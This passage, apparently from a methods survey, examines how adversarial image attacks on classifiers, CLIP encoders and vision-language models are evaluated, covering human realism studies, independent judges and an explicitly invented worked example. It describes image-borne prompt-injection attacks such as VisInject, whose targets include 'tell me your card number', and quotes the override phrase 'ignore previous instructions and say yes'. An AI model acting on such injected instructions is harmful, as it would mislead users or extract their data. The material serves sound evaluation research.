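Fazlija and colleagues define an unrestricted adversarial example by three conditions: the model's label is wrong, people rate the altered image about as real as an unaltered one, and the label that most people would give has not changed. If P(y | x) is the share of people who give image x the label y, they write the condition on labels as

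$$\arg\max_y P(y\mid x)=\arg\max_y P(y\mid x')$$

Their participants rated only how real the images looked. Nobody gave an image a label, so the study did not test this condition.

ACA and DiffAttack show why studies need to test separately whether an image looks real and whether people still recognise the same item in it. In SCOOTER, ACA's images looked more real than DiffAttack's, with a gap of 1.9 points against 2.4. In the user study by Zhang and colleagues, annotators recognised the same item far less often in ACA's images, with a score of 0.28 against 0.76. Consistent with SCOOTER, ACA's images scored better than DiffAttack's on six of seven automated measures of image quality that don't use the original for comparison.

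The two studies used different photographs and classifiers, and only Zhang and colleagues required the attacks to produce a particular wrong label, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the pattern fits how the attacks work. ACA draws a new and fairly natural picture, possibly of a different dog. DiffAttack damages the picture of the original dog, so the image looks artificial but the dog is easier to recognise. People asked only whether the images look real would prefer ACA's, although ACA seems to change the content more.

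The condition is also rather weak. Suppose 95% of people call the original a dog, while 45% call the altered version a dog, 40% call it a cat and the rest can't tell. The condition holds because "dog" is still the most common label, even though half the viewers have changed their answer. Reporting the percentage who gave each answer would reveal this.

### Letting a model stand in for viewers

A SCOOTER study with human participants costs about £215 per attack, while having GPT-4o rate 2,966 images cost about $5 at 2025 prices. Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o nearly the same instructions as the participants and showed it one image at a time.

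GPT-4o gave a negative rating, meaning "edited", to 89% to 95% of the altered images from four of the six attacks, but to only 61% of ACA's and 29% of AdvPP's. Its average rating for AdvPP was 0.5, on the "real" side of the scale, while people's was −0.5. People also found AdvPP the hardest attack to spot, so this is where a researcher would most need a reliable answer. People will probably notice an attack that GPT-4o flags, but they may also notice one that it misses. These results are for a 2024 model, and a newer one would need its own comparison with viewers.

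Automated metrics did worse. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 that compare an altered image with its original. TOPIQ, a neural-network metric, did best overall, but its correlation with people's ratings of individual images rarely exceeded 0.3 and was near zero for the cAdv, AdvPP and ACA attacks.

NCF was by far the most realistic attack as measured by Fréchet distance, which compares two collections of images by the average and spread of their embeddings, but people rated it lowest. NCF may have had a better Fréchet distance partly because it fooled the classifier more often. The researchers used only images that had fooled the classifier, about 2,700 for NCF and 240 for AdvPP, and Fréchet distances tend to be larger for small collections.

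Text-only judges can go wrong in another way. In *From Clouds to Hallucinations*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked systems that answer questions about satellite and aerial photographs. Such a system first uses a CLIP-style model to find written descriptions that match the photograph, then passes both to a vision-language model. The attack, CloudWeb, lays artificial clouds and haze over the photograph and adjusts them so the search returns descriptions of weather. With one CLIP-style model, the share of photographs with a weather description among the top five results rose from 0.7% to 43.3%.

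The clouds have to be visible for this to work. When the researchers made them more transparent, the share fell to 8.0%. They describe the altered photographs as visually plausible, meaning ambiguous rather than imperceptible, and say that artefacts can remain visible.

A language model counted "weather hallucinations" using the question, the retrieved descriptions and the answers before and after the attack, but not the photograph. It was instructed to count an answer as a hallucination if the answer mentioned weather that the earlier answer and descriptions did not support. If the vision-language model answered "a river partly covered by cloud", this could count as a hallucination even though a person looking at the altered photograph would also see cloud over the river.

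CloudWeb does more than add clouds for a model to describe. On 303 photographs, LLaVA-1.5 described clouds in 30.0% with CloudWeb and in 4.3% with random cloud-like noise. But Han and colleagues had chosen these photographs because CloudWeb had worked on them, so the comparison favours CloudWeb. To find out how many of the answers are wrong, someone would have to show people the altered photographs and ask whether they see clouds.

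### Why a swayed choice is not a changed name

Small changes made to mislead models can also influence people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) computed adversarial examples on several models and adapted the method to the early stages of human vision. Examples that transferred strongly between models also influenced how people classified images they saw only briefly.

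This result means that we cannot assume people are immune to adversarial attacks. But an influence on classifications is only a shift in how often people choose each answer, and it can be real without most people changing their answer to any picture.

A simple model of choice shows the difference. Suppose a viewer must answer "dog" or "cat", and the picture gives evidence of strength m for "dog", measured in standard deviations of the viewer's random error. The probability of answering "dog" is Φ(m), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An alteration that lowers m by 0.1 reduces this probability to Φ(m − 0.1).

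| Viewing | m before and after | "Dog" before | "Dog" after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief glimpse | 0.5 and 0.4 | 69.1% | 65.5% |
| Long look | 4.0 and 3.9 | 99.997% | 99.995% |

The alteration changes almost 4 answers in 100 after a brief glimpse, but about 2 in 100,000 after a long look. "Dog" remains the usual answer in both cases. A large study using the brief glimpse would easily detect the change, and could correctly report that the alteration affects human perception.

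The numbers are invented, and longer viewing may not always help this much, but the example shows why a forced choice can detect influences that a naming test would miss. When viewers are unsure, a slight influence decides some of their answers. They also cannot answer "I couldn't see it" or "a dog with odd fur", so guesses look the same as confident answers.

Forced-choice results can differ even more from the names people would give. Researchers could show two altered photographs of a vase and ask which one looks more like a cat. If 55% of people choose the photograph that an attack had moved towards "cat", the attack has influenced them, but presumably everyone would still call both objects vases. Before accepting that an alteration changed what people see, an evaluator should check what share of viewers gave the new name when they could give any name.

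### Designing a naming test

SCOOTER's methods for handling careless participants and analyzing results also work well for a naming test, but the question and the choice of images have to change. A suitable test for the dog on stone steps could work as follows.

Each viewer sees one picture and types the name of the main object. Viewers don't choose from a list, because a list that included "cat" would suggest the cat. They then answer whether the picture contains a dog, whether it contains a cat and, finally, whether it looks edited. The editing question comes last because asking it first would lead viewers to search for flaws.

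Each viewer sees only one version of the dog picture, because someone who has just named the original will remember the answer. One group sees the original, another sees the altered picture, and a third sees a control copy with random noise of the same perturbation budget.

The test should include **catch trials**. Some should show a single, unmistakable object, to identify people who type anything to finish quickly. Others should show content that really has changed, such as a cat in place of the original dog. If viewers don't report the cat, the test can't detect a change of content, and an answer of "still a dog" on other pictures would be weak evidence that their content is unchanged.

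Viewing time should be unlimited by default, since a claim about what a picture means to people is usually about people who can look at it properly. If the claim concerns a quick glance, as with a road sign or a social media feed, a separate group should see the pictures for a fixed, stated time. Screen size also matters. SCOOTER excluded phones and tablets, but participants' screens still differed in resolution.

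**Scoring.** The researchers should decide before the test which words count as naming each object. "Puppy" and "labrador" would count as the dog, and "animal" as neither dog nor cat. The people who sort the answers shouldn't know which version of the image each answer describes. The report should give the share of answers in each category: source content, target content, other objects and "can't tell".

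**Number of viewers.** Five annotators, as in the study by Zhang and colleagues, can judge many pictures between them but settle little about any single one. If none of n viewers names a cat, the share of all similar viewers who would do so could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Viewers, none of whom names a cat | Highest plausible share |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
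| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |

To show that the dog is still recognisable, the researchers also need to set a limit on how far the share of viewers who name it can fall, for the same reason that SCOOTER needed its 0.2-point limit. If they accept a drop of up to 10 percentage points, and 95% of people would name the dog in either version, about 60 viewers per version would give them roughly an 80% chance of ruling out a larger drop.

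These numbers apply to a claim about one picture. For a claim about an attack in general, it is better to test many pictures with a few viewers each, because some pictures keep their content better than others. Researchers should draw the pictures at random from those that fooled the model. If they choose examples by hand, they may pick the ones that look best, as Fazlija and colleagues suspect happened with some sample images in earlier papers.

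## Checking what other models report

Suppose an attack raises the cosine similarity between the dog photograph and the text "a cat" to 0.49, well above what most real cat photographs reach. That score applies only to the CLIP model used in the attack. Claiming that models in general associate the picture with "cat" requires testing it on other models and reporting the results.

### An independent judge and its controls

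Yang and Zhou tested whether higher similarity in the attacked encoder predicts that an independent model will detect the target. For the independent model, they used a ResNet-50, which differs from the attacked encoders in both design and training. It is an image classifier trained on photographs labelled with the 1,000 ImageNet classes, without captions.

If a model used as a judge finds no cat in an altered picture, it may just be bad at finding cats in unusual pictures. To rule this out, Yang and Zhou made positive controls by blending each source photograph with a real photograph of the target. The target photograph made up 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the result. A 50% blend of a dog and a cat looks like a double exposure. The judge's evidence for the target rose with each increase in the target photograph's share.

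To measure this evidence, they start from the score z that the judge gives each label. The margin of label a on an image x is

$$m_a(x)=z_a(x)-\log\Big(\frac{1}{999}\sum_{c\neq a}e^{z_c(x)}\Big)$$

which is the logarithm of the label's probability divided by the average probability of the other 999 labels. For an altered image x′ with target t, the evidence score is

$$S=\big[m_t(x')-m_t(x)\big]-\frac{1}{16}\sum_{a\in R}\big[m_a(x')-m_a(x)\big]$$

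where R is a set of 16 randomly drawn labels that includes neither the source nor the target. These shuffled targets are negative controls. They are needed because an attack can make the judge less sure of "dog", which raises all the other labels a little. If the margin of "cat" rises by 4 and those of the random labels rise by 1.5 on average, the evidence score is 2.5. The relative probability of "cat" has then grown about 12 times as much as that of a typical random label, 12 being roughly e to the power of 2.5.

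Before the main experiment, Yang and Zhou set a reference level of 5.37, the average evidence score of the 50% blends. An attack that reached this level would give the judge as much evidence of a cat as blending in a photo of a real cat at 50% does. The level is modest in one respect, because 50% blending raised the share of images with the target among the judge's five most probable labels by only 32 percentage points.

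### What the judge found

The attack raised each image's cosine similarity to the target text and lowered its similarity to the source text. Yang and Zhou ran it on ordinary CLIP and on two robust encoders, FARE and TeCoA. Each row of the table covers 300 photograph-target pairs.

| Attacked encoder | Budget | Similarity to the target | Evidence score | Target in the judge's top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
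| Ordinary CLIP | 4/255 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.3% |
| Ordinary CLIP | 16/255 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 1.0% |
| Ordinary CLIP | 64/255 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 1.3% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.7% |
| FARE | 16/255 | 0.35 | 2.44 | 8.0% |
| FARE | 64/255 | 0.38 | 3.40 | 19.0% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.3% |
| TeCoA | 16/255 | 0.28 | 3.16 | 12.3% |
| TeCoA | 64/255 | 0.32 | 5.24 | 29.3% |

At the largest budget, ordinary CLIP reached a similarity of 0.49, but the judge put the target in its top five for only 4 of the 300 images. TeCoA reached a lower similarity, 0.32, but the judge put the target in its top five for 88. A place in the top five doesn't necessarily mean the judge recognized the image as the target, since its first choice may still be the source.

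The budget of 64/255 allows each pixel value to change by up to a quarter of the intensity scale, so these images probably look obviously altered. The altered dog picture used a budget of 4/255, the only one tested at which most viewers might miss the change. At that budget, the judge ranked the target in its top five for at most 1% of images, whichever encoder the attack used, although ordinary CLIP already gave a similarity of 0.43.

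No encoder reached the reference level of 5.37, measured on 50% blends. TeCoA came close, with 5.24 at 64/255. When Yang and Zhou measured the blends again on other photographs, the level was 4.65, which TeCoA would have passed. They therefore leave open whether the best attacks match a 50% blend.

Running more optimisation steps did not help much. In an exploratory comparison at 64/255, a standard attack with 100 steps instead of 20 raised the similarity in ordinary CLIP from 0.49 to 0.63, while the evidence score fell from 0.75 to 0.61. With TeCoA, the similarity rose from 0.32 to 0.45 and the evidence score fell from 5.0 to 4.6. An evaluator comparing the two attacks by CLIP similarity would have preferred the 100-step attack, which left less evidence for the judge.

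### When a higher similarity is informative

Yang and Zhou also checked whether, within one encoder, the images that gained the most similarity gave the judge the most evidence. For ordinary CLIP, the rank correlation was between −0.04 and 0.00 at the three budgets, so the gain in similarity was almost useless for predicting the evidence. For FARE and TeCoA, the correlation was between 0.24 and 0.51.

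Correlations of that size leave many exceptions. If both quantities are roughly normally distributed and we pick two altered images at random, the one with the larger gain in similarity also has more evidence about 58% of the time at a correlation of 0.24 and about 68% of the time at 0.51, compared with 50% for guessing. Similarity in a robust encoder can therefore help compare groups of images, but it is a poor basis for a claim about a single image.

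Comparing similarities between encoders is even riskier. In the main experiment, the three encoders' order by similarity was the reverse of their order by evidence. Yang and Zhou predicted that this would still hold with six encoders, after they added SigLIP and two more robust versions of CLIP, called PMG and TRADES. The prediction failed, with a rank correlation of 0.03.

The two new robust encoders behaved like FARE and TeCoA. At 64/255, the judge put the target in its top five for 26.3% of images with PMG and 21.3% with TRADES. SigLIP did not fit the pattern because it had both the lowest similarity, 0.28, and the lowest evidence score, 0.35. Without it, the correlation across the other five encoders would be −0.70. Because the correlation depends so heavily on one encoder, it supports no general rule in either direction. The raw cosines also may not be on the same scale, because each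 encoder has its own typical similarity between a picture and a good caption.

Yang and Zhou also pooled the results for all the encoders and predicted whether the target would reach the judge's top five, first from the encoder and budget alone and then with the gain in similarity added. They scored the predictions by how often a higher chance went to an image whose target reached the top five than to one whose target did not. This score rose only from 82.9% to 83.9%, so the gain in similarity helped little once the encoder and budget were known.

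The study is a preprint from October 2026. It tested one attack objective on one set of photographs from 100 ImageNet categories, with no human viewers. The encoders ranked similarly under a second classifier at the two larger budgets, but that classifier was trained on the same 1,000 labels as the first, so both could make the same mistakes.

### Why robust encoders may leave more for others to find

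One explanation comes from research on robust features, which are patterns that help to predict a label and survive small changes to the pixels. Ordinary encoders also rely on faint, easily reversed patterns, which may explain why they match human judgments less closely than robust encoders do. Adding such patterns is the easiest way to raise an ordinary encoder's similarity to "a cat", but another model may not detect a cat if it has learned different patterns.

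A robust encoder ignores most of these faint patterns, so an attack on it has to add more pronounced features, such as fur texture or pointed ears. A classifier with a different design may well use the same features. This would explain why a robust encoder's similarity is harder to raise, why a rise in it gives some evidence of what other models will report, and why that evidence gets so much stronger as the perturbation budget grows.

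Yang and Zhou consider this account consistent with their results but did not test it. They used encoders that had already been trained in different ways, so the encoders differ in more than robustness. Unlike FARE, for example, TeCoA was trained with ImageNet's category names, which are also the judge's labels. That could explain some of TeCoA's lead over FARE. A cleaner test would train several encoders the same way and vary only the strength of the attacks during training.

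### A new picture generated from the same embedding

An earlier study, *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023), produced a wider gap between how an altered picture looks and what its embedding represents. It attacked ImageBind, which places images, texts, sounds and other inputs in one embedding space. With full access to the encoder, the attack altered photographs to move their embeddings towards those of randomly chosen texts, such as "A photo of a" followed by a label.

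The attack succeeded when measured with ImageBind itself. Real photographs had an average cosine similarity of 0.29 with their own labels. Altered photographs reached 0.57 with the target label at a budget of 1/255 and 0.96 at 16/255, where ImageBind assigned the target label every time.

The researchers then gave the embeddings to an image generator, which produced a new picture from each. A separate classifier, trained on labelled photographs, classified both the photographs and the generated pictures.

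| Picture shown to the classifier | Original label | Target label | Target in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| Altered photograph, 16/255 | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| Picture generated from the original's embedding | 42% | 0% | 2% |
| Picture generated from the altered photograph's embedding | 0% | 64% | 92% |

Yang and Zhou cite the 0% and the 64% as evidence that similarity and recognition can diverge, and the original study supports this, but the two figures concern different pictures. The 0% refers to the altered photographs. The classifier found the target in none of them and still gave 77% of them the original label. The 64% refers to pictures that the generator drew without receiving the photograph's pixels, so it shows what the embedding contains but not whether another model would find the target in the photograph.

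The 64% is more worrying for someone who runs a system built on ImageBind, because that system will act on the embedding. Zhang, Jha and colleagues therefore count a wrong generated picture as a successful attack. The 0% is the relevant figure for judging whether the altered photograph "means" something else.

Two tasks that use the same embedding can need different levels of similarity. When the researchers could only submit images to ImageBind and read the scores, they first stopped each search once ImageBind chose the target label. The average cosine similarity was then 0.26, and ImageBind chose the target label for 98% of images, but the classifier gave that label to none of the pictures generated from the embeddings. After longer searches, the cosine similarity was 0.37, and the classifier gave the target label to 38% of the generated pictures.

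The same study shows why a related model is a poor independent check. The table gives the share of images for which another encoder chose the target label, at a perturbation limit of 16/255. It includes two designs of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

| Attack computed on | ImageBind | OpenCLIP, ViT | AudioCLIP | OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | – | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT | 100% | – | 1% | 0% |
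| AudioCLIP | 0% | 0% | – | 92% |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 0% | 0% | 88% | – |

ImageBind's image encoder started from a ViT version of CLIP, and AudioCLIP's from a ResNet-50 version. An evaluator checking an attack on OpenCLIP's ViT would have found perfect agreement with ImageBind but almost none with AudioCLIP. Related models often agree even when the attack fails on all others. The AudioCLIP figures come from a partly trained version, because the attacks didn't transfer to the finished one. Images optimised on both OpenCLIP designs at once fooled ImageBind in 100% of cases and the partly trained AudioCLIP in 90%, so an attacker can overcome the difference between designs by optimising on both.

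A model's answer may also depend on how the image was processed beforehand. When the researchers saved the altered photographs as JPEGs, ImageBind chose the target label for only 5% of them. Attacks designed to survive JPEG compression raised the figure back to 88%. *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) describes another defence, which regenerates the suspicious image several times with a generative model and combines the results. This defence cut the attack success rate on ImageBind to near zero. The JPEG result suggests that any such defence should be tested against attacks designed to defeat it.

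### Name the target, confirm it, deny the source

A vision-language model can describe a picture, so an evaluator can ask it about the source and the target separately. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar did this for the dog on stone steps and their other image pairs. They count their attack, token-level representation alignment (TokRA), as a strict success only if the model identifies the target as the main object and answers that the target is present and the source is absent.

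| Budget | Qwen3-VL confirms the target | Qwen3-VL, all three | Qwen2.5-VL confirms the target | Qwen2.5-VL, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 35.0% | 8.7% | 38.8% | 6.8% |
| 4/255 | 80.6% | 38.2% | 79.5% | 33.0% |
| 8/255 | 98.3% | 64.4% | 96.4% | 66.1% |

At 4/255, Qwen3-VL confirmed the target in 378 of the 469 pairs, named it as the main object in 254, and met all three conditions in 179. The attack's success rate is therefore 81%, 54% or 38%, depending on which of these results counts as success.

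The conditions are separate because attacks can meet one without the others. A rival attack optimised the picture until Qwen3-VL answered a question about the main object with the target. The attack did well on that question, but the model often still reported that the source was present, and the strict success rate stayed at about 24% from 4/255 to 16/255. Under another attack, which matched embeddings at an earlier stage of the model, the model reported at 16/255 that the source was absent in 31% of pairs but named the target in fewer than 1%.

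Yes-or-no answers need a baseline too. With that last attack at 1/255, Qwen3-VL confirmed the target in 8.1% of pairs but named it in only 0.4%. Some of these photographs may contain the target in the background, since they come from COCO, whose scenes often show several objects. Asking the same questions about each unaltered photograph would show how often the model confirms the target without any attack.

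Pictures that fail the strict test can still mislead a model. In "semantic fusion", the model's answer combines the source and target in one plausible scene. One attack moved a film scene of a woman outdoors towards a clip of someone peeling potatoes. The model described a woman outdoors peeling something with a knife. When asked for the main object or activity, it answered "banana", which appeared in neither video.

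Strict success sets demanding requirements for content, but here it is based on the attacked model's own report, so the 38.2% is no reason to expect that another model would report a cat.

### Changed answers without the intended content

*VisInject* measures how often an attack changes a model's answer and, separately, how often the new answer contains what the attacker wanted. The targets are phrases such as "visit www.example.com" and "tell me your card number". The attack first computes an image that pushes several models towards the phrase. It then uses AnyAttack's network to turn that image into a faint pattern and adds the pattern to an ordinary photograph or screenshot, with a budget of 16/255.

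Four vision-language models answered 15 questions about each picture, with and without the pattern, which gave 6,615 pairs of answers.

| What happened to the answer | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The wording differed clearly, by automatic text comparison | 66.4% |
| The answer changed substantially or completely, by a language model's rating | 46.6% |
| Anything related to the target phrase appeared | 0.756% |
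| The target phrase appeared verbatim or nearly so | 0.030% |

The wording changed about 88 times as often as any trace of the target appeared. The last row covers two pairs, both on a screenshot of program code, where the model described a web browser and included the address. On a scanned shipping bill, another model described a payment receipt with an account number, which counted as a partial success for the card-number phrase. Bills often contain account numbers anyway, so random noise with the same budget would be a useful control for cases like this.

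The 66.4% average combines two extremes. Three of the models gave a differently worded answer in at least 98.6% of pairs, while BLIP-2, which accounts for a third of the pairs, never did. A change in wording can also be minor. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the wording changed in every pair, but the language model rated only 56.2% of the changes as substantial or complete.

A second language model re-rated a sample without seeing the first model's answers. Their agreement on whether the target appeared was 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *VisInject* calls the second rater a "human labeller", but it was Claude Opus 4.7, so the figure measures agreement between two models, not agreement with people.

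These rates don't apply to attacks that replace a dog with a cat, because a photograph can show a cat but hardly any photograph shows the sentence "ignore previous instructions and say yes". No answer showed any sign of that phrase. An evaluator can conclude only that, if a paper counts every changed answer as a success, its reported successes may include almost no answers that contain the target.

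### Rating two captions from 0 to 1

Most recent attack papers have a language model rate how similar two captions are, which is a softer measure than strict success. *Beyond Random Starts* compares captions of the altered and target pictures and requires a rating of at least 0.5, while Kwak and colleagues compare the altered picture's caption with the target text and require a rating above 0.5. The studies also use different language models as raters, so their success rates are not quite comparable.

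A caption that still describes the source image can score high. We can illustrate this by replacing the rater with a simple score, the number of objects two captions share divided by the number of distinct objects across both. In this example, the target caption is "a cat on a sofa".

| Caption of the altered picture | Shared objects | Different objects in both | Score | Strict success possible? |
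|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A cat on a sofa" | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | Yes |
| "A dog and a cat on a sofa" | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | No |
| "A cat on stone steps" | 1 | 3 | 0.33 | Yes |
| "A dog on a sofa" | 1 | 3 | 0.33 | No |

The second caption passes the threshold even though it still includes the dog, while the third, which has no dog, fails because the background differs. If the target caption were "a cat", the answer "a dog and a cat" would score exactly 0.5, which is a success under the rule in *Beyond Random Starts* but a failure under the rule used by Kwak and colleagues. A real rater doesn't count objects like this, and one that ignores fine detail would probably give the third caption a higher score. That would correct the error on the third caption but not the one on the second, where the dog remains.

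The published averages suggest that many successes fall short of a full match. In the main comparison of *Beyond Random Starts*, the strongest attack used three surrogates and succeeded on 69.0% of images, with an average score of 0.588 across all images. The successes therefore averaged at most 0.85, and that assumes every failure scored 0. The shortfall of at least 0.15 could come from a remaining source object or from a harmless difference in the background, and the score doesn't distinguish between them.

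Another possible problem is that source and target captions are similar before any attack, for example when both images show dogs. This seems to be rare in *Beyond Random Starts*, since AnyAttack succeeded on only 0.4% of the same ImageNet pairs. If similarity often reached 0.5 without an attack, even an ineffective attack would have had a higher success rate.

The caption score would be far more informative if the rater also compared the altered picture's caption with a caption of the original. High similarity to the target and low similarity to the original would suggest that the attack replaced the original content, while high similarity to both would suggest that it fused the two. A yes-or-no question about the original object would catch most of the cases this comparison misses.

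### Why captions and classifiers disagree

Despite its faults, the caption score can provide independent evidence. In *Beyond Random Starts*, the attackers computed the changes on surrogate encoders. Commercial models not used in that step then described the target at rates between 32% and 72% on the main test set. In Yang and Zhou's experiment with ordinary CLIP at the same budget of 16/255, the independent judge ranked the target in its top five for 1% of images.

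The attacks differ in several ways that could explain this. Yang and Zhou used 20 steps to raise an image's similarity to a text in one encoder. *Beyond Random Starts* used 300 steps to match a target image at several layers of five encoders, including one trained without captions. A change that works on all five is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one encoder.

Open vision-language models often use image encoders trained on images and captions, as Qwen3-VL does with SigLIP 2, so they may respond to some of the same faint patterns as the surrogates, while a ResNet-50 trained only on labels may not. Several vision-language models could therefore agree on a cat for the same reason that ImageBind agreed with OpenCLIP, in which case their agreement would be weaker evidence than the same number of independent answers.

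Testing the ResNet-50 and the commercial models on the same altered images would help separate these explanations. If the ResNet-50 also identified the targets from *Beyond Random Starts*, the stronger attack would be the likely cause. If it still labeled an image "dog" when the commercial models described a cat, the alterations would have changed the image's meaning only for models with a similar training history.

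## A worked check of one claimed attack

An invented paper makes this claim about an attack on a vision-language model: "On 100 images, mean LPIPS is 0.07. CLIP similarity to the target rises from 0.20 to 0.48, and the attack succeeds on 90% of images by caption score. The content is unchanged for people." The other results in this section are also invented, except those with a named source.

Each of the 100 photographs has its own source and target, such as the dog on stone steps and "a cat". The attack raises the cosine similarity between the picture and the target text in CLIP ViT-B/32. Its loss also contains an LPIPS penalty, and no pixel value may change by more than 8/255.

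Before running any checks, an evaluator should ask for all 200 image files, original and altered, in a lossless format. An attack can work on unrounded pixel values inside a program but fail when saving the image rounds them. The evaluator should also ask how the researchers chose the photographs. If they kept the best 100 of 1,000 attempts, none of the rates below would describe the attack in general.

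### What the 0.07 measures

The evaluator needs to know the form of LPIPS, the network, the channel weights and the image size. A paper can give much of this in one sentence, as *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) does when it states that it uses the VGG version of LPIPS with weights learned from BAPPS.

The LPIPS distance also depends on the software settings. Lightning AI's implementation, documented in *Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS)*, offers three networks and by default takes pixel values from −1 to 1, but many programs store them from 0 to 1. With the default setting, the software would process those images as pale, low-contrast pictures and return the wrong distance.

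Suppose the researchers reply that they used the weighted squared form with AlexNet on images of 224 by 224 pixels. The evaluator recomputes the mean from the files and gets 0.07 with those settings, but 0.11 with VGG. The first part of the claim becomes "mean LPIPS is 0.07 (AlexNet, weighted squared form, 224 pixels)". This figure is not directly comparable with the limit of 0.5 that Laidlaw and colleagues used, which is in the unweighted root form. The evaluator cannot yet tell from this figure whether people would notice the change.

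### Harmless edits and the worst picture

Next, the evaluator should make harmless edits to the same 100 originals and measure them with the same settings, recording the largest distance as well as the mean. Lightning AI's software returns an average over all the pictures it receives, so the evaluator has to run it on one pair at a time to find the largest distance.

| Change to the originals | Mean LPIPS | Largest LPIPS |
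|---|---|---|
| Saving again as a high-quality JPEG | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Cropping by two pixels and resizing | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Random noise, 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| The attack | 0.07 | 0.31 |

The attack's average distance is close to the crop's and below the noise's. But 12 of its 100 pictures have distances above 0.14, the largest for any noisy picture. Those 12 average 0.22 and the other 88 average 0.05, which gives the reported mean of 0.07.

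The check shows that the attack's mean LPIPS distance is similar to that of a two-pixel crop, and that 12 of the 100 attacked pictures change more than any picture with random noise added. No viewer has compared the pictures, so the check doesn't establish that they look unchanged.

### A metric that the attack did not use

The attack optimised both LPIPS and CLIP similarity, so each needs a check with a different metric. The evaluator uses DISTS to check visible change. The attack's mean DISTS distance is 0.12, against 0.10 for the random noise. Its LPIPS distance was lower than the noise's, so the attack may have reduced that distance without making the change any harder to see. The paper shouldn't describe the attack as less visible than noise.

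The evaluator uses DINOv2 to measure similarity to the target. DINOv2 can't compare an image with text, so the evaluator collects 20 real photographs of each target and averages the image's cosine similarities to them.

| Measure | Unaltered | Altered | Real photographs of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, cosine with the target text | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| DINOv2, cosine with photographs of the target | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.58 |

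In CLIP, the altered pictures match the target text better than real photographs of the target do, which is a warning sign. In DINOv2, the attack closes only 0.01 of the 0.47 gap between the unaltered pictures and real photographs of the target. The second part of the claim therefore has to name the encoder: "similarity to the target text rises from 0.20 to 0.48 in CLIP ViT-B/32, the encoder the attack optimised". Yang and Zhou likewise recommend limiting any claim about similarity to the encoder that produced the score.

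### What people call the pictures

The invented paper claims that "the content is unchanged for people" but includes no responses from people, which are needed to support the claim. To test it, the evaluator recruits 20 viewers and splits them into two groups of ten. Each viewer types the name of the main object in 100 pictures, 50 altered and 50 unaltered, and never sees both versions of the same photograph. Ten viewers therefore name the object in each version.

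The evaluator counts a label as unchanged if viewers' most common name for a photograph is the same for the altered and unaltered versions. This holds for 97 of the 100 photographs. Viewers name the source class in 94% of individual answers about altered photographs and 96% of those about unaltered ones, and hardly anyone names the target class.

How far could the true share be from 97%? The usual formula for a 95% interval is

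$$\hat p\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

where p̂ is the observed share, n is the number of photographs and z is 1.96. It gives 93.7% to 100.3%, and no share can be above 100%. If all 100 labels had stayed the same, the interval would have shrunk to exactly 100%, as if 100 photographs could prove that the attack never changes a label. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses the Wilson interval instead, because many of its rates are close to zero and come from small samples:

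$$\frac{n\hat p+\tfrac12 z^2}{n+z^2}\ \pm\ \frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p)+\tfrac14 z^2}$$

The Wilson interval contains every true share for which a result of 97 out of 100 would not be surprising. It is centred on 95.3% rather than 97% and runs from about 91.5% to 99.0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) explains that this shift keeps the interval from shrinking to zero width or going past 100%. With 100 unchanged labels out of 100, it would still run from 96.3% to 100%.

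The interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling the photographs, assuming the researchers drew them at random. It doesn't include the extra uncertainty from having just ten viewers per picture.

After naming their pictures, the viewers go through them again and say which ones look edited. They pick 34% of the altered pictures and 8% of the unaltered ones. The last part of the claim becomes "people gave 97 of 100 pictures the same name as before (95% interval 91.5% to 99.0%), although many of the changes were visible".

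### A classifier that played no part in the attack

To test whether other models associate the pictures with the target, the evaluator runs them through a ResNet-50 trained only on labelled photographs. The evaluator measures how often the target is among the model's five most probable labels, then compares that rate with the rates for pictures where it should be high and pictures where it should be low.

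| Pictures shown to the classifier | Target in the top five |
|---|---|
| Real photographs of the targets | 93 of 100 |
| Equal blends of the source and a real target photograph | 35 of 100 |
| Unaltered photographs | 1 of 100 |
| Unaltered photographs with random noise, 8/255 | 1 of 100 |
| Altered photographs | 3 of 100 |

The first two rows show that the classifier can recognise these targets, even in a blend. Yang and Zhou accept a negative result only if the same classifier passes such controls on the same measure.

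The Wilson interval for 3 out of 100 runs from 1.0% to 8.5%, so the result is compatible with no effect but rules out a rate close to the 35 out of 100 for the blends. The evidence supports only the claim that one named model reports the target in the altered pictures, not that the pictures show it to "AI models" in general.

Even this negative result applies only to one classifier and one way of computing the change. Yang and Zhou also ask researchers to state how they optimised the picture and how their method compares with stronger standard attacks.

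### What the 90% counts

A caption can count as a success while still mentioning the source. Success rates can vary widely depending on how success is defined. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports that M-Attack fooled the model UniDiffuser 73.3% of the time and reached the target 23.1% of the time.

The evaluator asks the attacked model three questions about each altered picture and its unaltered original: what the main object is, whether the target is present and whether the source is present. Each question starts a new conversation. *InfraPatch* (2026), which tests attacks on models for infrared images, counts a yes-or-no question only if the model answered "no" for the unaltered picture. The same rule here excludes 6 photographs in which the model reported the target before any alteration, perhaps because they had a cat in the background, and leaves 94.

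The answers fall into four groups, which follow the scheme that Zhang and colleagues used for pictures like the dog on stone steps:

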